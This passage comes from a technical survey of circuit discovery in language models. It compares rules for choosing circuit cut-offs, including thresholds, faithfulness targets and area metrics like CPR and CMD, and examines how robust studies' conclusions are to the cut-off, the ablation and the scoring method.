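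The simplest rule is to keep the top $k$ components, or the top few percent. Keeping the top five gives a faithfulness of 0.78. This rule suits comparisons between scoring methods, because no method can score higher just by keeping more components. But it doesn't guarantee that the circuit works. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges for versions of the indirect-object task. Their faithfulness was between −0.85 and 0.40, even on the kind of sentence used to find them.

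A minimum score lets the circuit's size vary with the task. In the example, keeping every component with an absolute score of at least 0.5 gives six components and a faithfulness of 0.84. But the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were half as large, the same threshold would keep only four components, even though their relative importance would be the same.

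ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, uses a minimum of this kind. It keeps an edge only if removing it raises the KL divergence by at least a threshold $\tau$. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran ACDC on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, however, it found the heads that lower the correct name's score only when $\tau$ was very small. A threshold that gives a small circuit can therefore leave out a whole type of component.

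A cut-off set as a share of the total does not depend on the scores' units, so halving every score would not change which components are kept. The researcher adds up absolute scores, largest first, until the sum reaches, say, 80% of the absolute total. In the earlier comparison of totals, reaching 80% took four of the ten components and reaching 90% took six.

The cut-off for attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one prediction on one prompt, is a share of this kind. To build a graph, researchers replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and error terms for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski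 and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for making these graphs, which are too dense to understand without pruning.

To prune a graph, the library takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence that each node has on every other node along all paths. Suppose feature P supplies half of feature Q's input, and Q supplies 40% of an output's input. That path gives P an influence of 20% on the output. The library keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total, and then prunes the edges between them in the same way.

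PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a page for one version of the software, lists default pruning thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, while the example in the library's paper uses 0.8 and 0.95. Before pruning, the software by default traces at most ten candidate outputs, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and at most 7,500 features.

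A pruned graph that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily preserve 80% of the model's performance. The influence calculation doesn't remove anything from the model, and it uses absolute values, so nodes that work against the prediction also count toward the 80%. Researchers have to test the pruned graph separately by intervening on its features.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) tries to avoid depending on one setting by pruning the same graph at several settings and keeping only the edges that remain in every pruned graph. In one run, three settings gave graphs of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus had 625 edges and retained 78% of the influence, exactly as the smallest graph did, while the largest retained 93%. This is expected, because a stricter setting mostly removes edges from the graph that a looser setting would give. The consensus is therefore close to the graph from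 the strictest setting, and the researcher still has to decide how strict that setting should be.

### Cutting by how well the circuit works

Another approach is to set a target faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. In the example, a target of 0.8 requires six components and a target of 0.9 requires eight.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used this rule to follow circuits through training. They studied four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 points in training. At each point, they scored the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over blended prompts, and looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the full model's performance. They found that larger models tend to have larger circuits, which they could not have found with a fixed number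 of edges because every circuit would have been the same size.

Testing every size would have been slow, so they used binary search, starting with a range from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. Binary search tests the circuit size in the middle of the range, moves to the smaller sizes if that circuit passes and to the larger sizes if it fails, and repeats. It needs about ten tests to search 1,000 sizes. But it finds the smallest passing size only if faithfulness never falls as the circuit grows.

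In the example, faithfulness falls from 0.84 with six components to 0.81 with seven, so with a target of 0.82, binary search returns a larger circuit than necessary. It tests five components (0.78, a fail), then eight (0.91, a pass), then seven (a fail), and returns eight without testing six, which would have passed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls the result of such a search "quasi-minimal". The circuit passes, and removing the next component in the order makes it fail, but stopping earlier in the list may give a smaller circuit that also passes. Tigges and colleagues report that circuit size can fluctuate considerably during training even when the algorithm stays the same. Some of that fluctuation could come from the search, if faithfulness crosses the target at several circuit sizes and the search returns different ones at different times.

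A percentage target also depends on which logit difference counts as 0%. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, and the replacement prompts swap the names, so that the fully ablated model gives −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 scores 80% if 0% means a logit difference of zero. It scores 90% if 0% means the ablated model's logit difference, because it recovers 5.4 of the 6 logits between the ablated model and the full one. Two studies with the same percentage target could therefore be using different standards.

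*LAWFUL* (2026) sets a series of faithfulness targets, from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. It repeatedly adds the component that most improves the circuit built so far, rather than following a fixed ranking. When the circuit reaches a target, it tries deleting the components added since the previous target, in eight random orders, and keeps the smallest result before continuing to the next target. This produces nested circuits, which show how many more components each increase in faithfulness requires.

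This search can still keep too many components, because one added at 0.3 stays even if later additions make it unnecessary. It can also miss components that work only together.

A researcher can plot size against faithfulness and choose a point on the curve, instead of fixing either one. The candidates are the circuits on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other circuit is better on one measure without being worse on the other. In the example, this rules out only the circuits of three and seven components, leaving eight of the ten sizes.

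One way to choose among them is to look for the elbow, the point where the curve is furthest above a straight line between its ends. The elbow is at five components when size is plotted on a linear axis, but at two on a logarithmic axis, which researchers often use when sizes range from tens to thousands of edges. The choice of axis has nothing to do with how the model works, so the elbow is a weak basis for a cut-off.

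*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chooses one threshold per model, based on circuit size and faithfulness on a control set of inputs, and applies it unchanged to all five sets it compares. Differences between the circuits therefore can't come from tuning the threshold separately for each set. They could still come partly from differences in effect size, since a shared threshold keeps more edges for a set whose effects are all larger.

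The last rule charges for each component and for any lost performance, and keeps the cheapest circuit. For a faithfulness target of 0.9, the cost could be

$$|C| + \lambda \max\left(0,\ 0.9 - f(C)\right),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components, $f(C)$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $\lambda$ is the penalty for falling short. At $\lambda = 100$, a shortfall of 0.01 costs as much as one component, and the cheapest circuit has eight components. At $\lambda = 10$, the five-component circuit costs 5 + 1.2 = 6.2, which is less than the 8 for meeting the target in full. Below about 4.4, the cheapest option is to keep nothing.

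Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for finding circuits, makes the same trade-off but applies the weight to the size term. Like Edge Pruning, it learns a mask by gradient descent, but the mask covers components instead of edges. PATCHES, van Breda and Acar's search, also penalizes size, but its penalty for missing the target is so large that the target is almost a strict requirement. Both methods can consider any combination of components, not just the highest-ranked ones. The choice of $\lambda$ is as open as that of any other cut-off, and $\lambda$ is harder to interpret.

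The table collects the results for the example.

| Rule | Setting | Components kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Minimum score | 0.5 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Share of absolute total | 80% | 4 | 0.62 |
| Share of absolute total | 90% | 6 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness target | 0.8 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness target | 0.9 | 8 | 0.91 |
| Faithfulness target, binary search | 0.82 | 8 | 0.91 |
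| Elbow, ordinary axis | – | 5 | 0.78 |
| Elbow, logarithmic axis | – | 2 | 0.45 |
| Penalty for shortfall from 0.9 | 100 | 8 | 0.91 |
| Penalty for shortfall from 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.78 |

An 80% share of the scores and an 80% faithfulness target sound alike, but they give circuits of four and six components.

### Scoring every cut-off at once

Researchers who want to compare scoring methods can avoid choosing a cut-off by testing many. Conmy and colleagues did this on tasks where earlier researchers had already worked out a circuit. If $C^*$ is the earlier circuit, $E$ is the set of all edges and $C_\tau$ is the circuit found at threshold $\tau$, then

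$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{|C_\tau \cap C^*|}{|C^*|}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{|C_\tau \setminus C^*|}{|E \setminus C^*|}.$$

Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for a random one. Of three methods, ACDC had the largest area on the indirect-object task, the later-year task and one of two small compiled models. But it did poorly on both compiled models until Conmy and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with zeros. Every threshold then recovered the circuit perfectly, so for those models the replacement value mattered far more than the cut-off.

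The area under the ROC curve is a poor measure of whether circuits are too large. In Conmy and colleagues' version, the earlier circuit for the indirect-object task has 1,041 of roughly 32,000 edges. A false-positive rate of 3.4% looks excellent on the plot, but it means about 1,050 wrong edges, enough to double the size of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the earlier circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. If so, a method scores worse for leaving out the unnecessary edges.

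Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use areas that don't require a known circuit. They use paired prompts, as ACDC does. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. The faithfulness of a circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

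If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the components that help with a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance. In the ten-component example, CPR is 0.62 and CMD is 0.38.

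In practice, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges) and join the points with straight lines. To compare different kinds of circuit, they count a whole head or MLP block as all of its outgoing edges, and a single coordinate of its output as the corresponding fraction of those edges. Circuits made of whole components score worse under this rule. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored a CMD (lower is better) of 0.38 when it selected components and 0.03 when it selected edges.

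### What an area hides

Half of the circuit sizes that Mueller and colleagues test are 2% of the model's edges or less, but the integral gives them very little weight. Sizes from 20% to 100% account for about 80% of the score, and sizes below 5% account for about 5%. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits often have less than 5% of a model's edges, so the sizes researchers usually care about barely affect the score.

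Random rankings had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the benchmark's language models. A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half the edges and then improved linearly. A method whose circuits were useless at 2% of edges and below but perfect from 5% upward would score about 0.034. EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A method could therefore score that well without finding a working circuit smaller than about 1,600 edges.

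The area under the curve can also be larger for the wrong model when two curves cross. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with a robust model, which was trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes. On the indirect-object task, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. The standard model needed fewer edges at 70% faithfulness, and the two tied at 80% and 85%. But at 90% the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the robust model needed 1,000, and at 95% they needed 16,000 and 2,000.

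According to the paper, the area measures how well incomplete circuits work, not how many edges a faithful circuit needs. The paper treats anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit. That seems reasonable, but it requires a cut-off, which using an area is supposed to make unnecessary.

Another problem with CPR is that it gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. The best CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small was 2.43, which means that, averaged over sizes, those circuits recovered more than twice the full effect. They were therefore a poor description of what the model does.

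CMD penalises overshooting, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it also penalises methods that score negative components correctly. CMD circuits rank edges by absolute score, so a method that correctly gives a component a large negative score will include it early, and faithfulness then drops. In the example, faithfulness falls from 0.45 to 0.20 when the −2.0 component joins the circuit. A method that missed this component's importance would avoid the drop and could score better.

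### Taking signs and connections into account

The order in which components are added to a circuit can matter as much as the cut-off. In the paper that introduced EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues chose edges by absolute score. They noted that signed scores would give better-performing circuits but would discard components that matter because they hurt performance. They also found that building the circuit backward from the output gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges.

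In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, the Technion's entry to the shared task, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on that backward search. They kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how they used them to choose edges.

Their first change was to drop edges whose sign is unreliable. They drew ten random samples from the training prompts (with replacement) and rescored every edge on each. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of edges scored positive in some samples and negative in others. They kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score did not include a fixed threshold. But they wrongly divided the spread across samples by the square root of the number of samples. The spread across bootstrap averages is already the standard error, so with ten samples their intervals are about three times too narrow, and the filter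 is more lenient than one using a true 95% interval.

They also set a minimum share of positive edges. For a circuit of $k$ edges and a ratio of 0.6, the first $0.6k$ places go to the edges with the highest positive scores, and the rest go to the remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. In the ten-component example, a three-component circuit with a ratio of 1 would contain the 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 components, but not the −2.0 component.

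Finally, they replaced the backward search with an integer linear program, which looks for the best choice of edges as a whole. If $a(e)$ is an edge's score and $x_e$ is 1 when the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, the program solves

$$\max \sum_e a(e)\, x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k,$$

while requiring every component between the input and the output to have at least one selected edge coming in and one going out.

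The backward search can fail because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the circuit can have only two edges. P connects to the output through an edge worth 3, and Q through an edge worth 2. The best edge into P is worth 0.1, and the best edge into Q is worth 5. The backward search picks the edge from P to the output and then the one from Q, which leaves both P and Q without an input, so nothing useful remains. The integer program picks the edge from Q to the output and the best edge into Q.

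The table shows the results on the public test sets. The new method combines the integer program with the ratio for CMD and with the filter for CPR.

| Model and task | CMD, backward search | CMD, new method | CPR, backward search | CPR, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
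| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each score improved in four of the six cases, mostly by a few percent or less. The CMD gains are also hard to interpret, because the improvement of 0.0014 for GPT-2 could come from raising faithfulness by 0.19 at 1% of edges, which would be a real advance, or by only 0.0035 at 50% of edges.

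Arad and colleagues report results on the competition's hidden test set for an entry that used all three changes. Compared with EAP-IG and the backward search, its CPR was higher in seven of nine cases, while its CMD was better in three, equal in three and worse in three. The largest difference was on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45.

Testing the changes separately gave equally mixed results. On the validation set, the ratio alone cut GPT-2's CMD on the indirect-object task from 0.041 to 0.022, but the filter alone raised Qwen's from 0.025 to 0.285. This is probably because edges removed by the filter can never return, so even the largest circuits can't match the full model, and large circuits have the most influence on the score.

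The results for different ratios are also hard to reconcile with the description of the method. With the integer program, a minimum of 60% to 90% positive edges gave exactly the same scores as no minimum. A circuit that is 90% positive also meets a minimum of 30%, so lower minimums shouldn't have changed the scores either. Yet minimums of 30% to 50% changed them in five of the six cases. The constraint may have worked differently in the code than in the description.

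Nikankin and colleagues call the gains modest. The integer program was much better than the backward search at maximising the total score of the selected edges, but its circuits were not much more faithful. The researchers take this as a sign that EAP-IG scores differ from the edges' true importance. Another possible reason is that separate scores can't capture how edges cancel or replace one another, in which case a better way of adding the scores wouldn't help.

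## Do a study's conclusions survive a different cut-off or test?

Claims about a circuit's size, its overlap with another circuit, or which of two models has the smaller circuit often change with the cut-off or the test. In the studies below, claims about what a circuit does on new inputs, or what breaks when researchers remove it, held up better. One reason is that the cut-off directly determines a circuit's size, whereas comparing two effects measured at the same cut-off can cancel out much of its influence. Researchers found these circuits with patching or gradient estimates, not direct logit attribution in the projection sense, but the same tests apply to circuits found by any method.

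### Where the 87% came from

Whether a circuit meets a faithfulness target depends on how faithfulness is tested. Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit as a set of edges, each at a particular position in the sentence, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it and got a score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) instead ablated the edges outside the circuit. The median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit's output favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model's did.

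To see how the two tests differ, suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C. B reads A's output and adds 2 to the logit difference. C adds 1 by itself, or 4 in total when it also reads A's output, so the full model's logit difference is 6. The circuit has edges from A to B, from B to the output and from C to the output, but none from A to C.

An edge-level test ablates the signal from A to C, which leaves 2 + 1 = 3, or 50%. A component-level test ablates only heads outside the circuit. All three heads are inside it, so the test also keeps a fourth edge, from A to C, and the circuit scores 100%.

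The free edge can also lower the score. If reading A's output reduced C's contribution from 1 to 0, the full model's logit difference would be 2. The component-level test would still give 100%, but the edge-level test would give 3 out of 2, or 150%. The extra edges in the indirect-object circuit must similarly have reduced, on balance, the logit difference in favour of the right name.

Miller and colleagues found that other details also affected the scores. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position than when they followed the positions in the circuit. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

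The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Averaging the two percentages (200% and 80%) gives 140%. On the real task, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

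*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports newer scores for four circuits on the same task, on a scale from 0 (the fully ablated model) to 1 (the full model).

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 |

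With a minimum of 0.85, the 26 heads pass under mean ablation but fail under resample ablation, so a researcher using resample ablation would have had to add more heads. The Edge Pruning circuits are the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation. This is probably because Edge Pruning also uses outputs from other prompts during its search, so resample ablation tests its circuits under the conditions they were optimised for.

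The right circuit can depend on the type of ablation, even when researchers know exactly how a model works. One of the compiled models that Conmy and colleagues used has an edge that matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces them with identical values and the circuit doesn't need the edge, whereas zero ablation removes them and the circuit does need it. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but judged the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues instead judged against the circuit that resample ablation requires, and adapted two of the three search methods to work on edges, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

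They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name. They also recommend testing a circuit in the form its authors describe, for example using edge ablation if they describe it as a set of edges. One therefore can't judge whether a circuit is too large without first specifying the ablation.

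### Two to three times the size, but the same conclusion

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task to test whether a model uses two mechanisms when two of its circuits have different edges. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The words come either from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mix that follows their frequency in the training data. The researchers ran ACDC on three samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

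They picked each model's threshold from the Pareto frontier on the control mix, out of 11 candidates spaced by a factor of about 2.5. The resulting control circuits contained between 2.6% and 32.9% of the model's edges. Moving one threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three, roughly in proportion to the change in threshold.

Edges that looked specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones, and this main conclusion barely changed at the neighbouring thresholds. It rests on a measure called transfer efficiency. The researchers started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, added the edges found for only one of them, and measured the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the added edges' own condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy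 by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest figure, 81%. At the neighbouring thresholds, transfer efficiency changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

A measure that cannot detect specialisation would also give stable results, so the researchers tested theirs where specialisation exists. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying and recall use different components. Transfer efficiency between the two averaged −0.06, so the measure can detect such a difference.

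The conclusion is less stable under a different ablation. With mean ablation, transfer efficiency in the largest model fell from 97% to 66%, although the gains were also much smaller (0.141 and 0.093) and did not differ significantly. With zero ablation, the gain in four of the five models was negative or too close to zero for a meaningful ratio. Trying neighbouring thresholds is therefore a fairly mild test of the conclusion compared with changing the ablation.

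The study's claims about size were less robust. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common ones, for example 4.9% of edges against 4.1% in Pythia-410M. This difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the work on subject–verb agreement, but transfer efficiency was still between 94% and 99%.

They also measured how much component-level testing can inflate accuracy. With only the edges shared by all five conditions intact, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one shared edge, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

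These increases are for the shared edges alone, and the complete circuits would have had less room to improve. In the largest model, the shared edges alone get about one prompt in eight right, yet they would easily pass a component-level test. A researcher who relied on that test to find the smallest faithful circuit would stop too early and report a circuit with far too few edges.

### A comparison that depends on the target

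*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares standard and robust models, and its conclusion does depend on the cut-off. Both models are GPT-2 small trained on another billion tokens, but the robust model's inputs were altered to cause mistakes. Both get over 99% of indirect-object prompts right. The table shows the smallest tested number of edges that reached each faithfulness target, with edges ranked by EAP-IG. The second pair of models differs from the main pair only in its training text.

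| Target | Main pair, standard | Main pair, robust | Second pair, standard | Second pair, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model's lead at 70% in the main pair is not reliable, because the second pair reverses it. The robust model's lead at 90% and 95% is more convincing, because all six adversarially trained versions in the main set needed at most 2,000 edges at 90% and exactly 2,000 at 95%.

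The standard model's edge counts grow so quickly because its faithfulness curve is nearly flat in this range. Faithfulness is 0.87 with 1,000 edges, 0.89 with 2,000, 0.90 with 4,000, 0.91 with 8,000 and 0.98 with 16,000. Few researchers could justify choosing a target of 87% over 92%, or the reverse, but the higher target would make the reported circuit 16 times as large.

The eightfold gap at 95% is also imprecise. The tested sizes roughly double each time, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 16. The robust model's faithfulness falls from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000, then recovers to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit counted only when every larger tested circuit also reached 95%, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the gap would shrink to a factor of two, while the fourfold gap at 90% would stay the same. The study ran only one circuit search per model, on 200 prompts,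 so it is unknown how much the sizes would vary with other prompts.

The gap may also depend on the task. On the later-year task, both models in the main pair first pass 90% at 256 edges, and the robust model has the smaller circuit only at 95%. This comparison is weaker than the one on names because the robust model is also worse at the later-year task.

Small circuits in both models do worse than ablating everything. With a single edge, faithfulness is −0.97 for the standard model and −0.98 for the robust one. It first becomes positive at 128 edges for the standard model and at 256 for the robust one. The paper says this is probably because the edges are ranked by absolute score, so some of the first ones chosen lower the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one. If the logit difference were 3 in the full model and −3 with everything ablated, a faithfulness of −0.97 would mean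 a logit difference of about −8.8, so restoring that one edge would push the model much further toward the wrong name.

This affects any rule that keeps a small fixed number of edges. At 64 edges, the two models have faithfulness scores of −0.46 and −0.53, so comparing them there would give almost no evidence about which has the more compact mechanism. The selection rule can matter more than the choice of model. Using a search that keeps the edges connected, instead of taking the top-scoring edges, raised the area under EAP-IG's curve by 0.81, while the gap in area between the two models was 0.27.

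### Overlap depends on the cut-off too

Researchers often compare circuits by their overlap, which is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap depends partly on size. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of the model's components, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p},$$

which is 5% when each circuit contains a tenth of the model and 18% when each contains three tenths. A looser cut-off therefore makes two unrelated circuits look more alike.

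*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses two cut-offs. The first keeps the top K% of components for each of 1,000 prompts. The second builds the task's circuit from the components kept for at least P% of those prompts. The study covers six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Raising P from 50% to 100% made EAP-IG's component circuits about three times smaller. When the researchers scored single neurons instead, raising P to 75% made the circuits five to ten times smaller, and at 100% almost nothing was left.

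The cut-off also affects which types of component the circuit appears to contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists entirely of MLP blocks when K is 10%, but attention heads make up 62% of it when K is 30%. The MLP blocks tend to have the highest scores, but the model has only 26 of them and 208 heads, so most of the components added at the higher cut-off are heads. Someone who used only one of these cut-offs could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which part of the model does addition.

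The same arithmetic can create overlap between tasks. At K = 10%, each prompt's list in Gemma has about 24 places, and MLP blocks fill nearly all of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so they overlap by at least 85% whatever the tasks are. In the two Gemma models, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 83% and 88% at this setting. At K = 30%, the overlap in all five models was between 53% and 62%.

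The components a study identifies for a task depend partly on its scoring method, and changing the method can change the circuit more than changing the task does. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks. In the two Llama models, the overlap between methods ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

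*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar comparison for edges. EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Across all five models, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the full model's accuracy. This is some of the strongest evidence that gradient-based circuits can be too large, although part of the excess probably comes from taking the highest-scoring edges without checking that they connect. The conclusion about word frequency also survived this change of method. EAP-IG's circuits had no consistent advantage on the band they came from, and the largest advantage at any size was 4.6 percentage points.

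The main result of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* was also fairly stable. Component circuits reuse the same components across prompts but are not specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred across prompts. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the differences were 1.6 and 36.1 points, and RelP showed the same contrast. Reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size, but the exact amount depended on the cut-off. For EAP-IG's component circuits at K = 10%, the average share of each prompt's list that belonged to the task's circuit fell from 61% to 38.5% as P rose from 85% to 100%.

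### A circuit can pass and still miss the model's mistakes

Most faithfulness tests average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right, so they barely measure whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used 100,000 indirect-object prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. Under mean ablation, the four circuits in the earlier table agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong, where they mostly preferred the correct name. Choosing between the two names at random would match the model on about half of its errors.

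Three of these circuits came from searches that aimed to match the model's full output distribution, so optimising for the right answer cannot fully explain the gap. The size of the gap again depended on the test. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, it was 84 percentage points under mean ablation and 51 under resample ablation. Resample ablation raised agreement on the model's errors from 15% to 41% but also lowered agreement on its correct answers.

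To find out what was missing, the researchers added heads back to Wang and colleagues' circuit at particular positions in the sentence. Adding 63 of these head-and-position pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts. Random additions of the same kind raised it to 41% at most. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, which changes how the S-inhibition heads work. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing the object information from these heads with information about a "snack" restored the right name.

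The same additions slightly reduced agreement on correct answers, from 99.3% to 98.9%, so testing only correct answers would have given no reason to keep them. Many of the additions are needed to explain why the model fails, even though they look unnecessary for explaining how it succeeds.

The gap between correct answers and errors does not appear on every task. When a small model continued the documentation of a Python function, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges matched 69% of errors and 66% of correct answers under mean ablation. On multiple-choice science questions, part of the gap arises because the model's errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80% of all correct answers and 55% of errors, but only 47% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained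 after the same adjustment for closeness.

The researchers recommend reporting agreement on correct answers and on errors separately, at a range of circuit sizes. The difference between the two can mislead if reported alone. For the hand-made circuit on the Python task, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the difference from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%.

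## Can a statistical test supply the cut-off?

A statistical test can supply a cut-off, but only after the researcher has decided what an unimportant component would look like. That decision can change the number of edges kept more than tenfold. The test keeps a component or edge only if its score is higher than a null hypothesis would plausibly produce. The null hypothesis might be, for example, that removing the component or edge has no effect on average. The test turns each score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis were true. Most of the tests below use scores from patching, gradients or the model's weights. One theorem concerns direct logit attribution (DLA), which in this section means the projection.

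### Correcting for thousands of tests

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. If none of them mattered and we tested each one at the 5% level, about 1,625 would pass by chance. The ACDC circuit for the indirect-object task has 402 edges, so false positives alone could make a circuit several times too large.

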